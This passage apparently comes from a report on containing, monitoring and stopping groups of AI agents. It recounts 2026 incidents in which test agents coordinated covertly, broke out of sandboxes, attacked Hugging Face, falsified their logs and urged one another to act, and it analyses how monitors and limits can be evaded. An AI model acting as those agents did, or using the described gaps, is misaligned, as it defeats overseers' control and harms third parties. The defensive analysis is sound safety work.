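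OpenAI reports that new isolation requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" because staff had to review paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

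Physically disconnecting the data centres would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said research teams would then have to work on site at data centres around the world, and doubted the extra security would justify this.

Containment can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. NVIDIA says agents may stray from their tasks when they meet a blocked action or a missing tool, and the September agent began testing its restrictions only after its permitted searches had failed. Designers can reduce this risk by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they lack the access to finish. In the health-device company, a rejection from the gate could include a way for the agent to ask for help or hand the task back.

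### Agents that need the internet

A stored copy of the web is useful for training, but an agent can't use it to find out where a customer's parcel is today. A company could let an agent that answers such questions reach only the approved web addresses of its three delivery firms, and send them only tracking numbers. An agent that researches competitors' products would be much harder to contain, because nobody can list in advance all the sites it may need.

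The company could split that job between two agents. One would browse the open web but have no customer records, company logins or access to the code. It would pass its findings, in a fixed format, to the second agent, which would have internal data but no internet connection. A malicious web page could still mislead the browsing agent, but that agent would have little data to steal. The second agent would need a restricted way to send questions back, since a free-text question could carry customer data to the browsing agent.

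This arrangement protects the company better than it protects everyone else. The browsing agent could still misuse other people's websites, as the agents that posted on the public wiki did. Its access is hard to make truly read-only because every page request sends some information to the site.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents open internet access during a hacking test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving outside services while looking for a way into the simulated network it was meant to attack. The institute said a possible contributing cause was that it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Clear instructions are worth adding, but an agent can ignore them. For agents with open internet access, safety therefore depends much more on the model's own behaviour and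 on how quickly someone can notice and stop misuse.

### The objection from unknown flaws

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that all large software has undiscovered flaws, and that a capable agent may find one before its supervisors do. She calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will try hard to find the remaining holes.

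OpenAI's own tests support her. After July, it kept a few connected services for purposes such as logging and authentication, then had teams of agents attack them. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents also escaped from virtual machines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in a data-compression tool that many other companies use.

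No single barrier has to be perfect if several others stand behind it and engineers keep testing and repairing them all. The same tests give this some support. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit while also hiding the activity from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a hidden route, but it suggests that an agent would have had to defeat more than one safeguard.

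The September escape is a less reassuring example of layers in practice. The network restrictions and the automatic shut-off both failed. An alert did reach staff, who stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. By then, the agent had sent its first question to the chatbot and 18 further requests for help. The one layer that worked ended the incident, but it would have been too slow to stop an agent that could do serious harm in a few minutes.

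OpenAI tests its containment by having its strongest models attack it, but training is meant to produce a stronger model, which may find flaws that the testers missed. OpenAI could narrow this gap by using the new model as a tester at intervals during training, though it would then depend on that model to report every flaw it found.

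## Oversight architectures: which agents and programs watch which

OpenAI's staff could stop the September escape because they received an alert. Such alerts come from monitors, programs or models that read agents' actions, messages or reasoning and raise alarms. People can't read everything a group of agents writes, so software does most of the watching, and much of that software runs on AI models. The main designs differ in what the monitor can see and stop.

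| Design | What it sees | What it can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor for each agent | One agent's actions, messages and reasoning | Block or question that agent's next action | Different agents hold the parts of a harmful result |
| A monitor of the whole network | Who sends what to whom, and how the traffic changes | Raise an alarm about a pattern, or close a channel | Agents use a channel nobody connected to it |
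| Tiers | Everything at the first tier, and above that only what the tier below passes up | Give hard cases more scrutiny, including a person's | The first tier wrongly clears a case |
| A central governor | Totals, such as money, computing time and messages | Slow or halt one agent or all of them | Agents stay just under its limits, or someone takes it over |
| Market-like rules | Identities, transactions and past conduct | Fine an agent, exclude it or refuse it entry | Penalties don't change the agents' behaviour |

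### One agent's log, or everyone's messages

The simplest design gives every agent its own monitor. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which a monitor can check its agent. For example, the monitor can filter what the agent reads, test its plan against the rules, control its access to tools and search the results for anomalies.

Before the July incident, OpenAI had a system of this kind for its own coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it read tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions set off a moderate alert, many because OpenAI's own testers had provoked one, and no real session set off the highest-level alert. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately. That is a weak test of what it misses, because employees probably report the obvious cases, which are also the easiest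 for a monitor to catch. The system reviewed actions after they happened, so it could not prevent them.

At the health-device company, separate monitors for each coding agent would approve both changes to the partner site, because neither change exposes customers on its own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a monitor that tracks interactions, transactions and information flows across a whole network of agents. It would look for patterns such as circular payments, or a cluster of agents whose links become so stable and busy that the agents work as a unit.

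A network monitor can detect some problems without interpreting the messages. The July agents were supposed to work alone, so their sudden burst of messages would have looked odd in any record of traffic between them. But the monitor has to be connected to the channel, and OpenAI had not thought of its package store as a channel. The partner site is even harder to monitor because the two coding agents never exchange messages, so a monitor would have to compare the code they wrote.

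### Tiers that pass hard cases upward

Close reading of every action by the best available model is expensive. Hospitals have a similar problem with specialists' time, and they let nurses and general physicians handle most cases and refer the rest. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a system of AI agents on this pattern to judge medical questions and requests that could endanger patients. It works as follows:

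1. One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, such as a general physician or a cardiologist. Another assigns the chosen experts to three tiers.
2. Each expert in the first tier returns a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to pass the case up.
3. A single yes is enough to start an escalation. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments.
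4. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and gives the verdict.

Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives. It responded appropriately to 64.6% of a set of prompts that doctors and engineers had designed to provoke bad answers, compared with 60.6% for a debate between models. It also led on three other tests, but only the triage lead clearly exceeds the study's margins of error.

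In experiments that removed or rearranged tiers, removing the first tier reduced safety the most and removing the third reduced it the least. Putting the strongest models in the first tier was almost as safe as using them everywhere, while putting the weakest there was worse. These results are a reason not to save money by having a cheap model screen every case. A case that the first tier clears never reaches the later tiers, so if the first tier recognises only 80% of dangerous cases, the whole system can't catch more than 80%.

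The researchers also planted agents that rated risks as low and resisted escalation. Safety fell as their share grew, though less than in two rival systems. Tiers therefore protect against a few bad reviewers, but not when most reviewers collude with the agents they review.

A person can serve as the last tier. In a small study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. The system often escalated cases to a human even when its agents were more than 90% confident, because they had rated the risk as high or critical. Escalating based on risk seems sensible for any company, since a rule triggered only by low confidence would miss confident errors.

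### A governor with budgets and cut-offs

A central governor tracks totals and enforces limits on them, so it doesn't need to judge individual actions. Qi and colleagues describe budgets for the text a model may process, the time it may take, and the money or energy it may use. In July, the agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Tighter budgets might have kept some of them off it, but would also have cut short honest work on hard tasks.

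Tomašev and colleagues add automatic cut-offs modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. A sudden rise in messages between agents could trigger one, as could a group of agents taking most of the computing power or creating new agents quickly. The response would start with slowing one overactive agent or raising the cost of its transactions, and could go as far as pausing all but essential work. Full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Traffic like the surge that brought down OpenAI's package store on 4 July could trip such a breaker without anyone having read a message.

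An agent can evade a fixed limit once it learns what the limit is. If 100 messages a minute triggers a cut-off, it can send 99. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and to stay hidden from the agents. A halt also has to stop every program an agent has started and every task it has handed to others, so the governor needs a current list of these programs and tasks.

The greater danger is that a person or a group of agents takes control of the governor, and can then switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. The July agents would also have taken control of any governor that relied on the package store they took over, or on the same administrator login.

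### Market-like rules

Tomašev and colleagues consider a larger setting than one company's software team. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of many specialised agents with different owners, which trade services and together can do what none of them could do alone. Training a single model would not be enough to align such a system, so they propose regulating the dealings between agents.

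In one proposed design, everything that enters or leaves the agents' market passes through known, monitored gates. Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. It registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines what it can access, and it loses access if it breaches trust. A tamper-resistant ledger records actions and decisions so that investigators can trace a harmful outcome back to its origin. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits assets, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

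The rules would also charge agents for harm that falls on others. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a high fee to add the text. An agent adding something new and verifiable would pay little.

A company that owns all twenty coding agents would gain little from deposits, because it would be fining itself. The rules make more sense between firms, such as when the health-device company's purchasing agent deals with its suppliers' agents. Even there, a fine changes behaviour only if the agent, or the owner who configures it, acts to avoid fines. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when they could see that the cheater had paid a penalty.

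Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. The gates that make the market useful are also possible routes out of it. Careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money, unless customers will pay more for a safety certificate. Sellers may also raise prices together without communicating, as they did in Lee's experiments. Much of the design has yet to be developed in practice, and the AI overseers that would decide who loses a deposit could be fooled.

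The proposal relies on many imperfect layers instead of one strong one. Tomašev and colleagues say these layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Every design that adds a second watcher depends on the same condition.

### Why a second monitor helps less than it seems to

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful acts.

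Now suppose that 30% of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in a log that both of them read. The common cause makes both monitors miss 3% of harmful acts at once. Each monitor misses another 7% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide about 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of the time. Together they miss about 3.5%, which is three and a half times as many as the independent pair. In general, if each monitor misses a share *p* of harmful acts and a share β of those misses has a common cause, both miss roughly

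β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

A third monitor with the same weakness barely helps, lowering the total from 3.5% to just over 3%, because it misses the same 3% as the others. Keeping two monitors and halving the misses they share lowers the total to about 2.2%. An engineer who has money for one improvement should therefore look for weaknesses the existing monitors share before buying another.

Monitors may share a log, an administrator login, a set of instructions or an underlying model. A shared log matters in the July case because some agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Two monitors that read the same false record will both be misled. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. If that is right, the monitors had a source of evidence that the agents could not corrupt.

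### How often different models make the same mistake

Monitors bought from different companies may still share a common cause of failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

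Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the correlation between two models' errors averages ρ, then *n* models are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.391, the nine were worth 2.2. However many similar models one adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

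The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the items right, while its best member alone got 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

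The models in Kohli's panel are now old, but newer ones seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. These are their results on 400 pairs:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth how many independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
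| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Although the three leading models come from different companies, they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two monitors each missed 10% of harmful acts and their errors were this closely correlated, about 6% of harmful acts would get past both, which is worse than in the 30% example. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Preference training was one possible cause, but training three small models this way did not reproduce the effect.

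Errors by strong and weak models were only weakly correlated (0.07). Two leading models would both choose the wrong response about 4.8% of the time, but a leading model and a small open-weight one would do so only about 3.6% of the time, even though the small model is wrong a third of the time. However, the mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the two leading models, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.

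A majority vote can also reject a right answer that some of the models gave. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But safety monitors don't have to vote, since a company can treat any single objection as an alarm. Drexler assumes this arrangement in arguing that one honest critic is enough.

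These studies used exam questions, sentence puzzles and comparisons of responses, and none tested monitors on agents that were breaking rules. People also disagreed about many of Kohli's items. The exact correlations may therefore not carry over to monitoring. But all the studies found shared errors far above chance, across different tasks and models, so a company that assumes its monitors are independent needs evidence for that assumption.

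### How many alarms are real

Treating every objection as an alarm catches more harm, but it also produces more false alarms, which are already a problem with one monitor. Suppose a group of agents takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

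The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless actions makes most alarms false. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless actions.

Two such monitors can be combined in two ways. Suppose that 30% of their misses and 30% of their false alarms have common causes.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
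|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 |
| Alarm if either objects | 96 or 97 | about 1,690 |
| Alarm only if both object | 83 or 84 | about 305 |

The right rule depends on what an alarm does. If it only delays one action until an agent supplies a better reason, the health-device company can act on either monitor's objection. If it stops all twenty coding agents and the day's release, the company might want both monitors to agree, or a stronger model to review the alarm first. Either way, people will have to investigate the remaining alarms, and even 388 a day would be too many for one supervisor.

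A much lower false-alarm rate is possible. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts across at least ten million sessions, or at most one per 10,000 sessions. But a developer can always reduce alarms by making a monitor less sensitive, and the published figures don't include how many harmful sessions this one missed.

Decoys can avoid this trade-off. The company could plant a login for a customer database that doesn't exist. No coding agent has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost every alarm would be real. OpenAI is adding similar decoys to its research systems. They catch only agents that look for access they shouldn't have, so they would miss the two coding agents whose permitted changes expose the customers' purchases.

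### What OpenAI's monitors would have caught in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether monitors could stop a large group of capable agents. Before July, OpenAI used monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in the hacking tests from which the attack came.

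The filters OpenAI uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work on the test itself and spoiled the measurement, so OpenAI had a reason to leave them out. That doesn't explain why there were no monitors, since a monitor that only reads and alerts staff doesn't change the score. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

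OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the incident's records and found that they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

Hindsight considerably weakens the first of these findings, because OpenAI used its investigation of this incident to improve the monitor and then reported how well the monitor recognised the same incident. The result doesn't show what the version available in early July would have done, and it is a poor guide to the next incident, which may look different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the improved monitor. A more sensitive monitor usually raises more false alarms, so staff might have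 received the crucial page among many others.

Still, an ordinary monitor would probably have noticed something, because agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party and that this was probably unauthorised. In September, the monitoring was in place before the escape and produced an alert, so that incident is better evidence of detection than any rerun of July.

A page in July might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had already received warnings. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also alerted the company on 27 June. Neither warning led OpenAI to recognise the larger problem. Under its new procedure for the most severe alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the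 alert is false.

OpenAI's other main finding, on prevention, comes from a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its task while attempting the July hacking problems. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the harness and standing instructions that customers get than with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses in research. Hindsight is less of a concern here, because OpenAI had not designed the customer version around the incident. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI wrote the test after the incident. OpenAI's use of "could" also implies that the reduction was smaller in some conditions, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

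A rate for each agent also doesn't show how a group would behave. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and one agent that finds a way in can share it with all the others. But the others would have been less willing to use it, so the risk from the group could fall by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI would have to rerun whole groups under both sets of instructions to find out.

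Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these findings, and METR's investigation did not cover them. The findings about monitors also depend on agents still writing down what they are doing, and there is evidence that reasoning logs become less informative when models have information that the logs are read.

A second monitor is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence. OpenAI is adding sensors to the machines that record what programs do, regardless of what the agents write. The health-device company could have one monitor read the coding agents' reasoning and another read only the database and network logs. The two monitors would have separate logins and use models from different developers. The second monitor would understand less about why an agent did something, but an agent that kept its plans out of its reasoning would still have to access the database to carry them out.

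## Human supervision and the power to stop

An alarm protects the health-device company's customers only if someone can act on it in time. People can supervise the coding agents by approving each action before it happens, by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, or by setting rules that software enforces.

### Approving, watching and setting rules

Human approval works well when an action cannot go ahead without it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval. A human maintainer's refusal was enough to keep the code out.

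Many approval steps are weaker than this. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose design only lets a person confirm a decision the software has in effect already made. They accept that approval can give real control, but only if the designers can explain why the system as built allows the person to judge.

Watching takes less attention, because the person looks closely only when there is a reason to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work on one job for a long time. The monitor reviews the whole session so far, not just the latest action. If it finds signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Pausing first keeps the agent stopped while the user is asleep or busy, whereas an alert alone would leave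 it running.

Rules set in advance need the least human attention while the agents work, and they are the only option when events move faster than people can. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the pump that injects fuel into an engine. Engineers can control it with fixed limits because they can describe every situation that matters. Nobody can do that for twenty coding agents, because although the company can write a rule that keeps them out of the customer database, it can't list every pair of individually harmless changes that would together expose a customer's purchases.

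The company will therefore need all three methods. It could use fixed rules for the database, a monitor for everyday coding and human approval for releases.

### What a supervisor needs

With any of these methods, the supervisor needs to understand what the agents are doing and have the authority, enough time, and a working means to stop them.

Understanding often depends on instruments. Manheim and Homewood compare them to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed more accurately than the driver can sense it. The software team's supervisor would need a similar instrument for the group, such as a display of which agents are changing the same part of the website.

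The authority to stop an AI system is of little use without a working way to stop it. In a hypothetical example from the Eurasia Review article, a military operator finds that an AI system's data are unreliable and withdraws its permission to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but the system had delegated some of the work to another agent, which keeps changing shipments through a separate service.

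The article also divides the time a response takes into four parts. Human intervention can prevent the harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(deliver) + *t*(confirm) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(harm) is the time until unacceptable harm occurs. Suppose a faulty change makes the company's website send 200 wrong text messages a minute. If the monitor takes two minutes to notice, the supervisor five to decide and the stop command one to take effect, 1,600 messages will have gone out before the supervisor even begins to confirm that they have stopped. If the company can tolerate only 100 wrong messages, it needs a limit that software applies automatically.

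The company should plan for the slowest case when estimating how long a stop command takes, because the average can be misleading. If a command takes ten seconds in 99 cases out of 100 and an hour in the other, the average is 46 seconds.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on supervising robots provides a rough formula for how many machines one person can handle. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and other researchers developed this measure, called fan-out, in the early 2000s:

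fan-out ≈ unattended time / attention time + 1.

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably without a person, and attention time is how long the person must then spend on it. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the formula gives 30/2 + 1 = 16 agents per person, because the person has time to attend to the other fifteen while one works alone.

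Now suppose each of the twenty coding agents needs one minute of attention every ten minutes. Each works unattended for the other nine minutes, so one person can supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 agents. The company needs two supervisors, and this work will take up all their time.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because a supervisor who switches between agents has to remember what each was doing. If this adds a minute to each request, the formula gives 9/2 + 1 = 5.5 agents per person, and the company needs four supervisors.

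Requests also arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose they come in at random, each takes the supervisor exactly one minute, and agents continue with other work while they wait. If the supervisor is busy half the time, the average wait is half a minute. If the supervisor is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is four and a half minutes. That delay may be harmless for a request to change a button's colour, but it matters a great deal for an alarm, so alarms need to go to the front of the queue.

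The formula also treats the agents as independent, as robots searching separate rooms might be. If two supervisors each take ten coding agents, 100 of the 190 pairs of agents are split between them. The agent that adds the page of purchases and the agent that adds the name lookup could easily have different supervisors, and neither supervisor would see both changes. Hiring more supervisors gives each agent more attention but makes this problem worse, unless someone is also assigned to compare the agents' work.

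Rules that let software clear routine changes can reduce the reviewing load. A careful review might take 15 minutes, so reviewing the team's 120 daily changes would take 30 hours. If software could safely clear 100 routine changes, one person working an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each of the remaining 20. But the two changes to the partner site could both look routine, so the saving depends on whether the software can recognise which changes affect personal data.

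### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Even supervisors with enough time may stop checking properly. They may examine requests less carefully as the requests pile up (approval fatigue), or follow a machine's suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it (automation bias).

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Users may have been tired of the requests, or most requests may have deserved approval. In Anthropic's analysis of usage records, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have kept supervising the agent, but by watching it instead of approving each action. However,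 the records can't establish that experience caused the change, because people who use an agent 750 times may have been different from the start.

Planting errors is a better test, because the researcher knows which suggestions people should have rejected. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

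Reading one scan at a time is a narrower job than supervising twenty agents, so these percentages won't carry over directly. But the software team's supervisor has a similar task, because the reviewing agent has already given a verdict on each change. The results suggest that hiring experienced engineers would help but would not solve the problem.

The company could test its supervisor the same way, by occasionally planting a faulty change that the release system will block even if the supervisor approves it. It could also hide the reviewing agent's verdict until the supervisor has reached a view. That would make the two checks more independent, though each review would take longer.

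### The warnings OpenAI missed

An organisation with attentive staff and working alarms can still miss what is happening. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's staff came across the agents' unauthorised communication several times before the attack on Hugging Face.

In late May, one team saw the message board that agents had made in the package store. On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning the research network and raised an alert. OpenAI says responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using the package store both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

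The agents continued for another week, until the outage of 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders still did not understand that there was a message board or why it mattered, and the tests soon resumed.

The responders to the 27 June alert correctly identified its cause and had days to act, but they did not understand how serious the problem was. Detection was therefore not the main failure. The responders may have found the problem easy to dismiss because the agents were taking a hacking test, where some hacking is normal. Knowledge of the problem was also spread across the organisation, and the leaders who handled the July outage had not put it together.

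Agents that were supposed to work separately were sending each other messages, which was a reason to stop the test whatever happened later. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, when staff had other alerts to deal with. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It adds that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, so recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

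A shared definition could help with that. On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, the team that saw the message board in May would at least have had a category for reporting it.

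### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, its monitors are supposed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaches of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

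The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the test went on because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but agents really were scanning the network. The rule would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. But the responders could still have called it false because it came from an approved hacking test. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the authority to pause work and to restart it.

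Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That would have been fast enough to limit much of the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling machines across several clusters. But an hour would be too slow for some of the agents' decisions. According to OpenAI, when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

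OpenAI is also building software to end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. Other new tools will let responders halt all tests of a certain kind, or all tests that use a certain type of agent. An automatic shut-off failed during the September escape, weeks after OpenAI had announced the rule. That failure is a reason to test these tools thoroughly.

Automatic shutdown also has to cover failure of the monitors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices call for shutdown policies for when monitors go down or someone tampers with them. Without such a policy, agents could keep running unmonitored for as long as a fault lasted.

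### Why a group is harder to stop

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the strongest AI systems have no single kill switch, because they run across many computers. A company can turn off individual servers, but it first has to know which ones matter.

Stopping an agent that works alone can be as simple as ending its program and cancelling its login. In a group, the agent may already have passed work to others, which continue without it. It may have copied a credential into a shared file, where any other agent can read it. And if several agents were partway through connected changes, stopping them can leave the system in a state that none of them intended.

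OpenAI ran into the credential problem on 19 July. In a separate test, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used the keys to create new administrator credentials. Shutting down the agents that had originally taken the keys would not have prevented this.

The clean-up took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six sets of programs that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down too.

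The UK AI Security Institute responded much faster than OpenAI, ending its agents' runs and isolating the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI, because the institute's agents had not escaped the test environment, while OpenAI's had administrator access to the systems that responders were trying to clean up. Still, it suggests that containment makes agents easier to stop, because responders have fewer places to search.

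### Stopping the software team

Suppose the health-device company is releasing a change that moves customers' phone numbers from the old "phone" field to the new "mobile" field. The release program has converted 6,000 of 10,000 records when the supervisor learns that it is attaching some numbers to the wrong customers. The website has already sent 400 reminders to the wrong people. The coding agents are building other features that depend on the new field, and the orchestrator has fifteen more tasks waiting.

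1. **Stop new work.** The supervisor closes the task queue first. Otherwise the orchestrator might treat each stopped agent as a failure and give its task to another.
2. **Revoke access.** The company cancels the credentials of the orchestrator, the coding agents and every program they have started, including the release program. This is much easier if each delegated task has its own credential, which stops working when the parent's does. Saul (2026), who manages a team that responds to customers' security incidents at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list all such accounts, keys and delegated permissions before an incident. He also advises them to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking the live service.
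3. **End what is running.** Some programs can continue without a valid credential because they logged in earlier. The company has to close those connections and cancel any reminders waiting to go out.
4. **Confirm that activity has ceased.** The supervisor checks the database, the network and the text-message provider's records, since an agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence. The check also has to last long enough. If one of the programs runs every hour, ten quiet minutes prove little.
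5. **Repair the state.** The company returns to a known good state where it can, and corrects the rest by hand or with new actions.

In this example, stopping the release program at once would leave 6,000 records in the new format and 4,000 in the old one. Letting it finish its current record avoids damaging that record and takes almost no extra time. But if the supervisor suspected that the agents were acting against the company, an immediate cut-off would be safer, even if it meant more repair work. The company should decide beforehand which kind of stop to use for each kind of alarm.

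A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state to which the company can return. The company can easily return the code to that morning's version, but returning the customer database to the same point would erase every order placed since. Instead, the company needs compensating actions, new actions that cancel the effects of earlier ones. It could move each of the 6,000 numbers back to its original place without changing the new orders. It can't unsend the 400 reminders, so it would have to send corrections.

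The order of these repairs matters. If another agent has already released a page that reads the "mobile" field, undoing the move first would break that page. The company has to undo the page before the move, so it needs a record of how the changes depend on each other. With twenty agents working at once, a company that starts tracing these dependencies only after an incident may take longer to repair the website than the agents took to change it. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, advises companies to design workflows so that they can stop an agent and reverse its actions, and to keep backups.

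Restarting is a separate decision. The October practices advise operators to check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown tools work before any agent resumes, and to replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during a model's training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it. The health-device company could restart with one or two coding agents and add the others once it has confirmed the repairs are sound.

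### Stand-down drills

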